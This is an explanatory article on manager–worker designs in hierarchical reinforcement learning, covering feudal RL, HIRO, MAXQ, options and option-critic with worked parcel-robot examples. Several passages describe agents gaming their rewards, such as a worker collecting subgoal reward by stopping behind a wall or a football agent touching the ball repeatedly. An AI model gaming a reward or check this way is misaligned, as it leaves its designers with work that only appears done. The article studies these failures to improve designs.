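# Manager–worker goal interfaces in feudal and hierarchical reinforcement learning

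## Managers, workers and the two rewards

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that divides the control of one agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, between levels. In the feudal form, named after a system that Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1992, an upper level called the *manager* sets short-term targets, or *subgoals*, and a lower level called the *worker* takes the actions. The manager learns from success at the whole task, while the worker learns from a separate reward for reaching the latest subgoal. If the subgoal or its reward is poorly chosen, the worker can keep collecting reward without making progress on the task.

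### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the *state* $s_t$ of its environment and takes an *action* $a_t$. The environment answers with a number, the *reward* $r_t$, and a new state. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is its rule for picking an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

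$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and favours quicker routes to a reward. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

Most algorithms work with estimates of the return. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The *Q-value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

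In one of Murphy's examples, three cells form a column with a dead end above the top cell and a goal below the bottom one. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy always moves down, and the cells have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting upwards from the goal. Moving up from the middle cell has a Q-value of only about 0.73, because the agent must then come back, so the advantage of that move is about −0.17.

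An agent does not know these numbers at first. A common way to learn them is *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of $V(s_t)$ slightly towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. Because each estimate is updated using the next state's estimate, the effect of a reward spreads backwards one step at a time.

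### Why long tasks with rare rewards are hard

Many tasks give no reward until the end. A robot carrying a parcel across a building may take hundreds of steps before it receives any. It must first succeed by chance, which is the problem of *exploration*, and then work out which steps mattered, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) attributes the difficulty of credit assignment to feedback that is "noisy, delayed, and with little or no information about the causes".

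Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, used a toy problem called a combination lock to separate the two difficulties. The lock is a line of states, each with two actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Random choices get twenty right in a row about once in a million attempts, so exploration alone looks hopeless. The researchers removed the need to explore by giving the learner data that covered the whole lock, but ordinary temporal-difference learning still did worse as the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096. Its errors were larger in states further from the goal, because each state's estimate is based on the next state's estimate and includes its errors. A version that added up 64 steps of reward before using an estimate made much smaller errors, whereas larger networks and slower learning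 rates helped little or not at all.

Distance also makes it harder to tell which action is better. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that when rewards are sparse, the relative advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a detour that wastes two steps lowers the value by about 0.018 when the goal is ten steps away. When the goal is 500 steps away, the same detour lowers it by about 0.00013, a difference easily lost in the noise of a neural network's estimates.

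### The loop

A manager shortens the distances. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a version of the loop that later work has often copied. HIRO's loop runs as follows.

1. Every $c$ steps, the manager observes the state $s_t$ and issues a subgoal $g_t$. In HIRO this is a desired change in the state, such as "six metres further east".
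2. At every step, the worker observes the current state and the subgoal and takes an action.
3. After every step, the worker earns the *subgoal reward*. In HIRO this is the negative distance between where the agent is and where the subgoal would have it be, $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$, so the best possible score is zero. A fixed rule restates the subgoal as the agent moves ("five metres further east"), which keeps the target in the same place.
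4. After $c$ steps, the manager earns the *task reward*, the environment's own reward for the whole task, summed over the interval. It then issues the next subgoal.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write the two levels' aims as separate formulas. With $R$ for the task reward, $r$ for the subgoal reward and $K$ for the number of intervals in an episode, the pair comes to

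$$J_{\text{manager}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma_m^{\,k} \sum_{i=0}^{c-1} R_{kc+i}\right]$$

$$J_{\text{worker}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{c-1} \gamma_w^{\,i}\; r(s_{t+i},\, g_{t+i},\, s_{t+i+1})\right]$$

The worker's formula does not include the task reward, and the manager's does not include the subgoal reward. The levels affect each other only indirectly. The manager's subgoal determines what the worker is rewarded for, and the worker's actions determine which states the agent reaches and therefore which task rewards the manager receives. The two levels can also use different discount factors. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), which brought the manager and worker into deep learning, notes that this lets the worker focus on immediate reward while the manager focuses on longer-term reward. In *S3* (2026),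 a manager still assigns a subgoal every $c$ steps to a worker whose reward depends on how close it gets, though the manager's reward includes an extra term on top of the task reward.

Suppose the robot with the parcel covers up to one metre per step, the goal interval $c$ is ten steps, and the task reward is 1 when the parcel reaches the right desk and 0 at all other times. The manager sets waypoints on a map. At the start of one interval, the robot is by the lift, and the manager sets a waypoint six metres to the east, at the mouth of a corridor. The worker drives straight there and waits. Its distances from the waypoint after each step are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 for the remaining five steps, so its subgoal rewards add up to −15. If it had never moved, they would have added up to −60. The manager's task reward for the interval is 0 because the parcel hasn't reached the right desk yet.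 The manager stores the starting state, the waypoint, the reward of 0 and where the robot ended up, then sets another waypoint.

The manager makes only 50 decisions over a 500-step delivery. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a success in the last interval is worth 0.61 at the first decision. For a single-level agent with the same discount factor per step, a reward on the last step is worth less than 0.01 at the start.

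### What the hierarchy buys

Supporters of hierarchy claim several benefits besides a shorter chain of decisions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, lists better exploration, easier credit assignment, transfer of skills to new tasks, and behaviour that people may find easier to interpret. The exploration argument is the most intuitive. A robot that tries random waypoints sees much more of a building than one that tries random wheel movements, which mostly jitters on the spot.

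In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the claimed benefits of hierarchy separately on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on tasks where ordinary, single-level agents made almost no progress. They then trained an ordinary agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had gathered. On every task but the maze, the ordinary agent could match the hierarchical one, provided it summed rewards over a few steps. Ordinary agents also became competitive when they used exploration methods based on hierarchy. On these tasks, most of the benefit therefore came from the data that the hierarchy collected rather than from easier learning from that data.

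Better exploration cannot be the only reason hierarchy helps, because it also helps agents that do no exploring. Park and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets of up to a billion recorded steps. On their hardest task, in which a robot arm moves many cubes in sequence, four standard methods failed completely. Splitting the policy into one part that proposes a subgoal and another that pursues it produced the first successes, even when both parts only imitated the recordings. The two results are consistent if the 2019 tasks were short enough for a single-level agent to learn, given good data, and the cube task was too long. Still, no method in the later study mastered all four of its tasks.

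A hierarchy is less flexible than a single-level policy because it may rule out the best behaviour, which a single-level policy can always represent. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't cover a stuck door, which needs a push and a jiggle. They also warn that discovering a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task directly. *VaDar* (2026) adds that a worker of this kind needs accurate subgoals in use as well as in training, and that checking whether it has completed them may take expert engineering or a larger model.

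### Three ways an interval can fail

If the corridor east of the robot by the lift ends at a locked door, **the robot reaches the subgoal and it does not help**. The worker earns the best available score, but the parcel is no nearer its desk. The manager chose a bad waypoint, and only the task reward can correct the choice, which is difficult because that reward is 0 for good and bad waypoints alike until a delivery succeeds. Kreidieh and colleagues also note that early in training the worker can hardly reach anything, so when a delivery fails, the manager cannot tell a bad waypoint from a good one that the worker missed.

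Suppose instead that the waypoint is a good one, just inside a room on the route, and that the designer counts any straight-line distance within a metre as arrival. The robot could drive up to the outside of the wall, stop 80 centimetres from the point and collect its reward. Or it could tip the parcel onto the floor because it drives faster empty, since the subgoal is only a pair of map coordinates and doesn't cover the parcel. In both versions **the worker earns the subgoal reward without achieving the subgoal's purpose**. Murphy gives the classic example of a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A better manager wouldn't solve the problem, because the manager already chose the right place and the fault is that the subgoal reward doesn't fully measure what the subgoal was for.

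Manager and worker are usually neural networks, so a designer could join them into one network and train all of it on the task reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against this because it would strip the manager's subgoals of "any semantic meaning" and leave them as internal variables of the network. In the robot's case, "six metres east" might come to trigger a left turn. The robot might still deliver the parcel, but a person who read the waypoints would learn nothing from them, and no other worker could take over the job. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore kept the two training signals apart. Their manager learns from the task reward which directions of movement are advantageous, and their worker earns a reward for moving in those directions.

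Goals can also lose meaning at the worker's end. Zhou and colleagues ruled out manager errors by giving workers ideal nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Workers trained by reinforcement did better than those trained by imitation with distant states as goals, which still did badly because a distant goal gives little information about what to do next. If a robot has to put three objects in place, up to six different orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't reveal much about which object to pick up first. Training on such goals makes the network attend more to the current state and less to the goal, and it continues to do so when the goal is nearby.

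A designer cannot tell from the two reward totals which failure has occurred. A robot stopped at a locked door and a robot stopped behind a wall both earn a high subgoal reward and make no delivery, so someone has to check where the robot stopped. When the subgoals have lost their meaning, the task reward can still be high.

A designer first has to decide whether the worker takes its goals only from its manager or runs as a ready-made skill, and how much task reward to give up for subtasks that can be solved separately. The designer also has to choose which goals the manager may set, how to score the worker, and whether the worker should see the task reward as well. The next steps are to train the manager to set reachable goals, add more workers, decide where to place safety constraints, and test whether the subgoals have any effect. Most of these choices also arise when one language model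 delegates to others.

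## The 1992 feudal design: reward the worker for obeying

The simplest rule is to reward a worker only for obeying its manager. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) applies this rule throughout a hierarchy modelled on a medieval fiefdom. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and decides how to reward or punish it, and its own manager, the *super-manager*, does the same to it. Every level between the top and the bottom is therefore both a manager and a worker, and only the bottom level moves the agent.

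No level needs to be programmed with the meaning of its commands. A command is an extra input, a label such as "South". The worker learns by trial and error which actions earn reward under that label, and the behavior it learns becomes the label's meaning.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Dayan and Hinton use the term *reward hiding* for the rule that a manager must reward its worker for carrying out a command, whether or not the result helps the manager satisfy the super-manager. Suppose the parcel robot has three levels. A dispatcher orders the route manager to get the robot into the east wing, and the route manager gives the driver a waypoint at the mouth of a corridor. There are four possible outcomes.

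| Does the driver reach the waypoint? | Does the robot get into the east wing? | Driver's reward | Route manager's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No, the corridor ends at a locked door | Yes | No |
| No, it takes a wrong turn | Yes, through another entrance | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

The driver earns its reward even at the locked door because Dayan and Hinton wanted workers to learn even from badly chosen subgoals. Most subgoals are bad early in training, so a worker rewarded only for useful results would earn almost nothing. Reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent at their own tasks before the system has reached the final goal.

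The wrong turn is harder to accept because the driver gets no reward for an outcome that both levels above it wanted. But rewarding the driver would teach it that it can ignore the waypoint. Dayan and Hinton leave the manager to decide what is best at the next level up.

Under reward hiding, therefore, only the manager can deal with the locked-door failure. Reward hiding also needs a better test of whether the worker obeyed than the one that rewarded a robot stopped behind a wall. Later experiments relax the rule by also giving the worker some of the task reward.

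The companion principle, *information hiding*, limits what each level sees. A manager sees the world only in as much detail as its choices require. A worker doesn't see the command its manager received, and a super-manager doesn't see how its manager carried out a command. Each manager does need the completion criteria for the tasks it sets and a rough measure of the effort they take. Information hiding is meant to let the upper levels make decisions using a coarse description of the world, with far fewer states to search.

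### The maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the design in a grid maze with a barrier and a goal square in an unknown place. They illustrate it with an 8-by-8 grid, which they split into quarters, then split each quarter into four smaller regions and each of those into four single squares. One manager is in charge of the whole maze, and the manager of each region commands the managers of the four regions inside it.

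There are five commands. North, South, East and West require the level below to move the agent into the neighbouring region on that side. The fifth, written \*, requires it to search for the goal inside the current region. The whole maze has no neighbouring regions, so the command at the top is always \*. A single square contains nothing smaller to search, so the bottom level has only the four moves.

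An ordinary Q-learning agent keeps a table with one Q-value for each action in each state. A feudal manager's table needs another index:

$$Q(x, g, a)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's location at the next finer level of detail, $g$ is the command from above, and $a$ is the command the manager might issue. The values in the maze are path lengths, so the manager favours low ones. If the top manager orders "South", for example, the manager of the agent's quarter compares its possible commands by the length of the path to either of the two smaller regions just across the southern border. It picks a command, with some randomness so that it keeps exploring. That command becomes the $g$ in the table of the level below, and the process repeats down to a move of one square.

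A single step may take the agent across a border at some levels and not at others. When the agent crosses a border at a manager's level, that manager can update its Q-value only if every level below carried out its orders. Dayan and Hinton write that super-managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". If a manager orders "South" and the agent mistakenly leaves to the west, the result is no evidence about whether "South" was a good order. In the parcel example, the route manager would learn nothing from the lucky wrong turn, even though that turn satisfied the dispatcher.

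This obedience rule discards much of the experience, especially at the start, when workers rarely obey. Dayan and Hinton found that the system at first learned entirely from the bottom up. Later the top levels also learned good commands and began to guide the levels below. The top levels had few states to consider, which made it easier for them to learn what to do.

A manager gets control back only when the state changes at its own level. An order to search for the goal in the wrong region could therefore keep a worker busy forever. Dayan and Hinton note that such cases need a time-out.

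### Slower, then faster

The main experiment used a 32-by-32 maze and compared the feudal system with single-level Q-learning. At intervals during training, Dayan and Hinton measured the average number of steps to the goal over all test locations. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves that carried out no higher-level order, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. After a while it learned much faster than the single-level agent, because a manager that expected the goal to be in a distant part of the maze could send the agent straight there. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system seemed to overtake the single-level agent after fewer iterations when the maze was more complex.

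After the goal was moved, the feudal system again started slowly, because it kept searching the old location, but it again overtook the single-level agent. Its lower levels had already learned to get around the maze, while the single-level agent had learned only to reach the original goal square.

Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the size of the advantage deserves little weight. They attribute the advantage to better exploration, which agrees with what Nachum and colleagues found in 2019.

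Newer evidence also suggests that a trained worker helps when the goal moves. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) trained a two-level feudal agent in a small grid of rooms and then moved the goal to a different room. The trained agent needed about 6,816 episodes to settle on a policy for the new goal, compared with about 8,620 for a feudal agent that started from scratch, and it ended with a higher reward. This 21% reduction doesn't count the episodes spent on the first goal, so the earlier training is worthwhile only if the goal moves more than once or the first task was worth learning anyway.

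### The weaknesses Dayan and Hinton saw

The trained system chose some bad moves. On one side of the barrier, it sent the agent north from a square where south would have been better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to how they divided the maze. A manager's order applies to a whole region, but the best way out can differ from one square to the next. Thomas Dietterich later formalized this kind of loss. The division into quarters was fairly arbitrary, but Dayan and Hinton expected poor results from any division whose large regions were not made of adjoining smaller ones.

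The system can also waste a lot of effort, because each worker must learn to carry out every command its manager might give, including commands that are useless for the task. In the 32-by-32 maze, single-level Q-learning needs 4,096 values, one for each of four moves in each of 1,024 squares. The bottom level of the feudal system alone needs five times as many, because it learns a separate set for each command. Dayan and Hinton therefore thought the design more useful where the task can change, since a skill that doesn't help with one goal may be needed for the next.

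Information hiding can hurt performance, because a worker that knew the super-manager's command could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. For example, a driver who knew that the parcel had to reach the east wing could ignore a waypoint in front of a locked door. But if designers gave every worker all the information that might help, each would face a state space as large as the original problem's, and the hierarchy would have no purpose.

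Dayan and Hinton were more worried that managers see only coarse states. Q-learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, which is called the *Markov property*, and coarse states can break this assumption. For example, two squares in the same quarter look identical to a manager that sees only quarters. If a wall runs between them, "South" may be easy from one and nearly impossible from the other, so the same order succeeds or fails for reasons the manager can't observe. Dayan and Hinton say this can make the problem insoluble, and suggest combining their system with a method that detects such cases and switches to a finer grid.

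Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (1999), calls this use of coarse states "unsafe" and says it is why Dayan and Hinton could not offer a proof that their method converges. He also worked out that a level can safely ignore part of the state, roughly, when that part affects neither the subtask's rewards nor how the rest of the state changes. For example, a taxi driving to a given address can ignore whether it has a passenger, because the route is the same either way, but a manager in the maze can't safely ignore which side of a wall the agent is on.

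Hiding state information from subtasks, where it is safe, can greatly reduce the number of values a learner needs. In Dietterich's taxi task, ordinary Q-learning needed 3,000 values. His hierarchical method, MAXQ, needed 14,000 when every subtask saw the full state, but only 632 when each ignored the parts irrelevant to it.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich reports that MAXQ also did better than the feudal system on Dayan and Hinton's own task. He attributes this to the feudal manager relying only on Q-values learned at its own level, whereas a MAXQ subtask adds its subordinates' estimates of the reward from their part of the task.

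### What later proofs guarantee

A feudal manager has trouble learning even when it observes the full state, because its worker keeps changing. An order that fails early in training may succeed later, after the worker has had more practice. This problem is called *non-stationarity*, and the usual proofs that Q-learning converges assume it is absent.

Carvalho, Melo and Santos, in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proved that a manager's Q-learning can converge anyway. Let $P_g$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities while the worker pursues goal $g$. They assume that the worker's turn ends at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The probabilities of where the agent will be when the manager next gets to choose are then

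$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k P_g^{\,k} = (1-\gamma)\,(I-\gamma P_g)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small change in the worker's policy makes a small change in $P_g$, and so only a small change in this expression. The same is true of the manager's rewards. If the worker's policy settles down, the manager's problem therefore settles down with it. Carvalho and colleagues then show that Q-learning on such a problem converges with probability 1 to the best values available with the worker's final policy. The manager must try every goal in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The argument extends to any number of levels.

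The proof assumes that the manager sees the full state, so it drops information hiding and doesn't cover the 1992 maze. It covers only finite sets of states and goals with values stored in a table, and it doesn't bound how long learning takes. *Reinforcement learning in convergently non-stationary environments* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2025) extends the convergence results to some deep learning methods, provided that the features the network learns also converge.

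Carvalho and colleagues also assume that the worker converges. A standard proof can establish this because the worker's problem in their model doesn't depend on the manager's policy. Manenti and Iannelli let each level's learning affect the other's. They also replaced the random stopping time with a fixed goal interval, as most practical systems use. Their proof requires the manager's learning rate to shrink faster than the worker's, so that the ratio of the manager's rate to the worker's approaches zero. The manager then changes so slowly that the worker has, in effect, always finished adapting to it. Under these conditions and some technical ones, both levels converge and their Q-values stay finite.

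In their grid experiment, a faster-learning manager sped up training, but one that learned too fast could miss the best policy. The well-tuned hierarchy ended up with the same total reward as ordinary Q-learning. Their manager also sees the full state, so neither proof covers the original design, which uses coarse states.

Convergence also does not guarantee that the hierarchy does its overall task well. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), a summary by Carvalho for general readers, describes the 2023 result as convergence to "the correct solution at all levels of the hierarchy". "Correct" here means best for the reward that the designer gave that level, and the proof allows any reward for the worker. Manenti and Iannelli call their end point a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither level can do better by its own measure unless the other changes.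 A delivery system can satisfy that definition while delivering few parcels if its driver has learned to collect its reward by parking behind walls and its route manager has learned to make the best of such a driver.

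## Choosing from a menu of skills: the options framework

A feudal manager specifies an outcome and leaves the worker to achieve it. A manager can instead choose from a menu of skills, such as "follow the corridor" or "dock with the charger", and where the agent ends up then depends on the skill. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave this interface its standard form in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* and named the skills *options*.

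### What an option is

An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set* $I$, the states in which it may start
- a policy $\pi$, which picks the actions while it runs
- a *termination condition* $\beta(s)$, the probability that it stops on arriving in state $s$.

An option for opening doors, for example, may start wherever there is a door. Following the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. A single action also counts as a one-step option, so a menu can mix skills with plain actions. Designers can also add a time limit, which prevents the feudal worker's problem of searching the wrong region forever.

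The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that every choice takes one step. A manager that chooses among options faces a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which choices last for varying numbers of steps. Sutton and colleagues show that any fixed set of options turns the first kind of problem into the second, and that Q-learning then needs only a small change. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps and stops in $s'$, the manager updates its estimate by

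$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted task reward collected along the way and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the parcel robot follows a corridor for ten steps, earns nothing, and stops where its best next option is worth 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for "follow the corridor" is $0.99^{10} \times 0.8$, or about 0.72. One update carries the value back over ten steps, where one-step temporal-difference learning would need ten updates. Because the options are fixed, the manager avoids the non-stationarity that complicates feudal learning.

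Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Each room had two options, one for walking to each of its doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds of planning with these options found the best route from every cell, whereas planning with single moves extended the region with known routes by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the problem, because none of them stopped there. Adding the four single moves to the menu fixed this.

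### Stopping a skill early

A manager that has learned the Q-values can use them to decide whether to interrupt a running option. At each step it compares $Q(s,o)$, the value of continuing, with $V(s)$, the value of choosing again. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting an option whenever $Q(s,o) < V(s)$ produces a policy at least as good as the original from every state, and strictly better from any state where an interruption might follow. The proof works because each interruption replaces one continuation with another of higher value.

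In one example, an agent crosses a plane using seven options, each of which heads straight for one landmark. If the agent must reach each landmark before switching options, the best route takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt an option partway, it cuts corners and takes 474 steps, with almost no extra computation. The best possible route without the landmarks takes 425 steps.

In the extreme case, a manager could reconsider its choice at every step, so no option would run for more than one step. Sutton and colleagues saw no harm in this, because the long options would still have made the Q-values quicker to learn. It becomes a problem when the options themselves are still being learned.

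### Learning the options from the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how an agent can learn its own menu of options. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy and termination condition from the task reward, at the same time as it learns the manager that picks between them.

The rule for learning when to stop follows from a short calculation. Suppose option $o$ is running when the agent arrives in $s'$. It stops with probability $\beta$, and otherwise continues, so the expected value at that moment is

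$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta\,V(s')$$

Raising $\beta$ changes this value at a rate of $V(s') - Q(s',o)$. Training therefore makes stopping more likely where choosing again is worth more than continuing the current option, and less likely where it is worth less. As Bacon and colleagues point out, this is a gradient form of the 1999 interruption test.

Option-critic has no subgoal reward, so a worker can't collect one by cheating. A robot that parks behind a wall earns nothing, because it hasn't delivered the parcel. The worker can still exploit a badly written task reward, as any agent can. The design also lacks the meaningful subgoals that Vezhnevets and colleagues wanted, since "option 3" means only whatever behavior it acquires in training. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options learned to use one for going up and the other for going down, which the researchers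 discovered by inspecting its play.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms. They moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and over 350 runs option-critic recovered faster on average than two single-level methods. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although the method wasn't designed to favor them. Agents with eight options beat the original deep Q-network, a single-level agent, on three of four Atari games.

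### Two ways for the options to disappear

The task reward depends on the robot's actions, regardless of which option produced them. A single option that has learned the whole delivery route earns as much reward as five options that each cover part of it, and so does a manager that picks a new option at every step. Both are effectively single-level agents, and the objective does not penalise either.

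Liu and Jing (2026) explain in *When Do Options Help?* why training drifts towards constant switching. If $V(s')$ is the value of the best available option, continuing the current option can never be worth more. The update therefore raises the termination probability $\beta$ wherever another option looks even slightly better, and never lowers it. Where the current option is still the best, stopping loses no value because the manager can pick it again.

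The opposite can also happen, with one option taking over the whole task. An option that does well early gets chosen more often, so it gets more practice and improves further while the others stay weak. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes option-critic's termination rule as favouring the best option and suppressing others that might have done nearly as well. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows a robot's path on which one option ran for the entire task, and attributes this to badly chosen training settings. Better settings may well prevent the collapse, but the designer then depends on them to keep several options in use, which the objective doesn't require. Language models that learn to delegate can degenerate in similar ways.

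### Charging for each switch

Bacon and colleagues had already added a small margin of 0.01 in favour of the running option. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave such margins a justification. Choosing takes computation, so the agent should pay for it. They subtract a *deliberation cost* $\eta$ from the reward at every switch, which changes the stopping rule to

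$$\text{raise } \beta \text{ only where } \; Q(s',o) + \eta < V(s')$$

An option that continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step then incurs an average penalty of $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that stops after every step and about 0.002 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Suppose the parcel robot is following a corridor, an option with an estimated value of 0.80, and passes a door to a room where entering has an estimated value of 0.81. With no penalty for switching options, the robot enters the room, even though the difference may be only estimation error. With a penalty of 0.02, it stays in the corridor but would still enter a room valued at 0.85. With a penalty of 0.10, it passes that room too. The agent therefore switches constantly when the penalty is too low and tends towards using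 a single option for everything when it is too high.

The right penalty for switching options also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a delivery takes 500 steps and the agent switches every ten steps, a penalty of 0.02 per switch adds up to 1 before discounting, which is as large as the reward for the delivery.

In the maze game Amidar, Harb and colleagues found that options without a charge soon stopped at every step. With one, they lasted much longer and ended mostly at intersections, where the agent has a real choice to make. The final scores from the simpler of their two versions, which counts only the immediate charge, were:

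| Charge $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Scores in all four games peaked at a charge of 0.02. The version that also counts future charges was much more erratic, scoring 8,700 in Asterix with a charge of 0.025 but 2,450 with 0.030. A leading single-level method of the time had higher published scores on Breakout and Hero than any of these agents, though its tests started the games differently. The charge clearly stopped option-critic from degenerating, but the evidence that using options is better than not using them is weaker.

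A penalty for switching options is easier to set when switching uses real resources. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) applied option-critic inside gpt-oss-20b, a language model whose layers each contain 32 sub-networks, or experts, and use four of them for each token of text. Swapping experts in and out of a graphics card's memory takes time, so Shen and Henderson treated a set of 16 permitted experts as an option and trained the model to match its original outputs, with a penalty for each change of set.

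By their measure, the original model needed a new set at 59% of tokens on a test of mathematics problems and answered 71.5% of the problems correctly. A switching penalty of 0.02 cut switching to 4.1% of tokens and accuracy to 64%, and a penalty of 0.04 cut them to 1.2% and 55%. Each test had 200 questions, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by six or seven points, but accuracy fell with every increase in the penalty on all three tests.

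### Changing what makes an option stop

Other remedies decide where an option should end without using the task reward. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains each option to end in predictable places by minimising the entropy of its final state, a measure of how widely its endings are spread. An option that always ends at the same doorway has zero entropy, while one that stops after every step ends all over the maze and has high entropy. In a small test problem, the method concentrated stopping on a single state that the agent often passed through, unless the initial probability of stopping there was very low. In the four rooms, the resulting options improved learning and planning.

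*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* instead makes options stop where the available options would behave most differently, since that is where a choice matters. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) also aims for diversity and estimates how well one can identify an option from its start and end states.

Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic stopgaps, because they hold off the drift towards switching without removing its cause. They also asked whether option-critic had succeeded because of long-running options. In a version of the four rooms that penalises every step, going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from 963 steps to 117. When they forced the agent to choose afresh at every step, so that no option could last, it still fell to 122.

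The extra options were making up for a fault in the workers. With option-critic's original settings, a worker settles on the first action that looks good in a given state and never tries another. In one test, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in 59% of states. Adding options didn't improve the individual options, but with eight, only 4% of states had no good option. Liu and Jing then made workers act at random a tenth of the time during the second half of training. In the original reward setting, a single option trained this way reached the goal in 55 steps on average. Without the random actions, a single option took 307 steps and eight options took 56.

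The result agrees with what Nachum and colleagues found about exploration. It is strong evidence about the experiment that made option-critic well known, but it comes from one floor plan, where a single policy can learn the whole task. It doesn't show whether lasting options help on tasks too long for a single policy to learn.

### Scalable Option Learning

Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, tested options on a much longer task, the dungeon game NetHack, in which a player must fight, explore and manage supplies over thousands of moves. Earlier hierarchical agents had typically learned from millions of steps, partly because a batch of experience mixes several policies with different rewards, which graphics cards process inefficiently. Henaff and colleagues put the manager and all the options into one network, with an extra input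 that selects which one it acts as. Their system, SOL, ran at least 25 times as fast as three earlier hierarchical methods, including HIRO and option-critic, and trained on 20 billion frames of play.

SOL trains each option on its own reward, which the designer specifies, rather than on the task reward. In NetHack, one of the two options was rewarded for increases in the game score and the other for increases in health. The manager learns from the score alone. It picks an option and also how long to run it, from 1 to 128 steps in powers of two, so there is no termination condition that could drift. SOL estimates each option's value without taking the manager or the other options into account, much as reward hiding requires. The two rewards keep the options distinct, but if one reward doesn't help with the task, the only possible correction is for the manager to pick that option less often.

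SOL clearly outscored single-level agents with each of three game characters, and was still improving at the end of training. One single-level agent received the same health and score rewards, added together in the best proportion the researchers could find, but did not benefit from them. A fixed sum makes the agent always cautious, because fighting reduces health. SOL's manager could have the agent fight and then recover.

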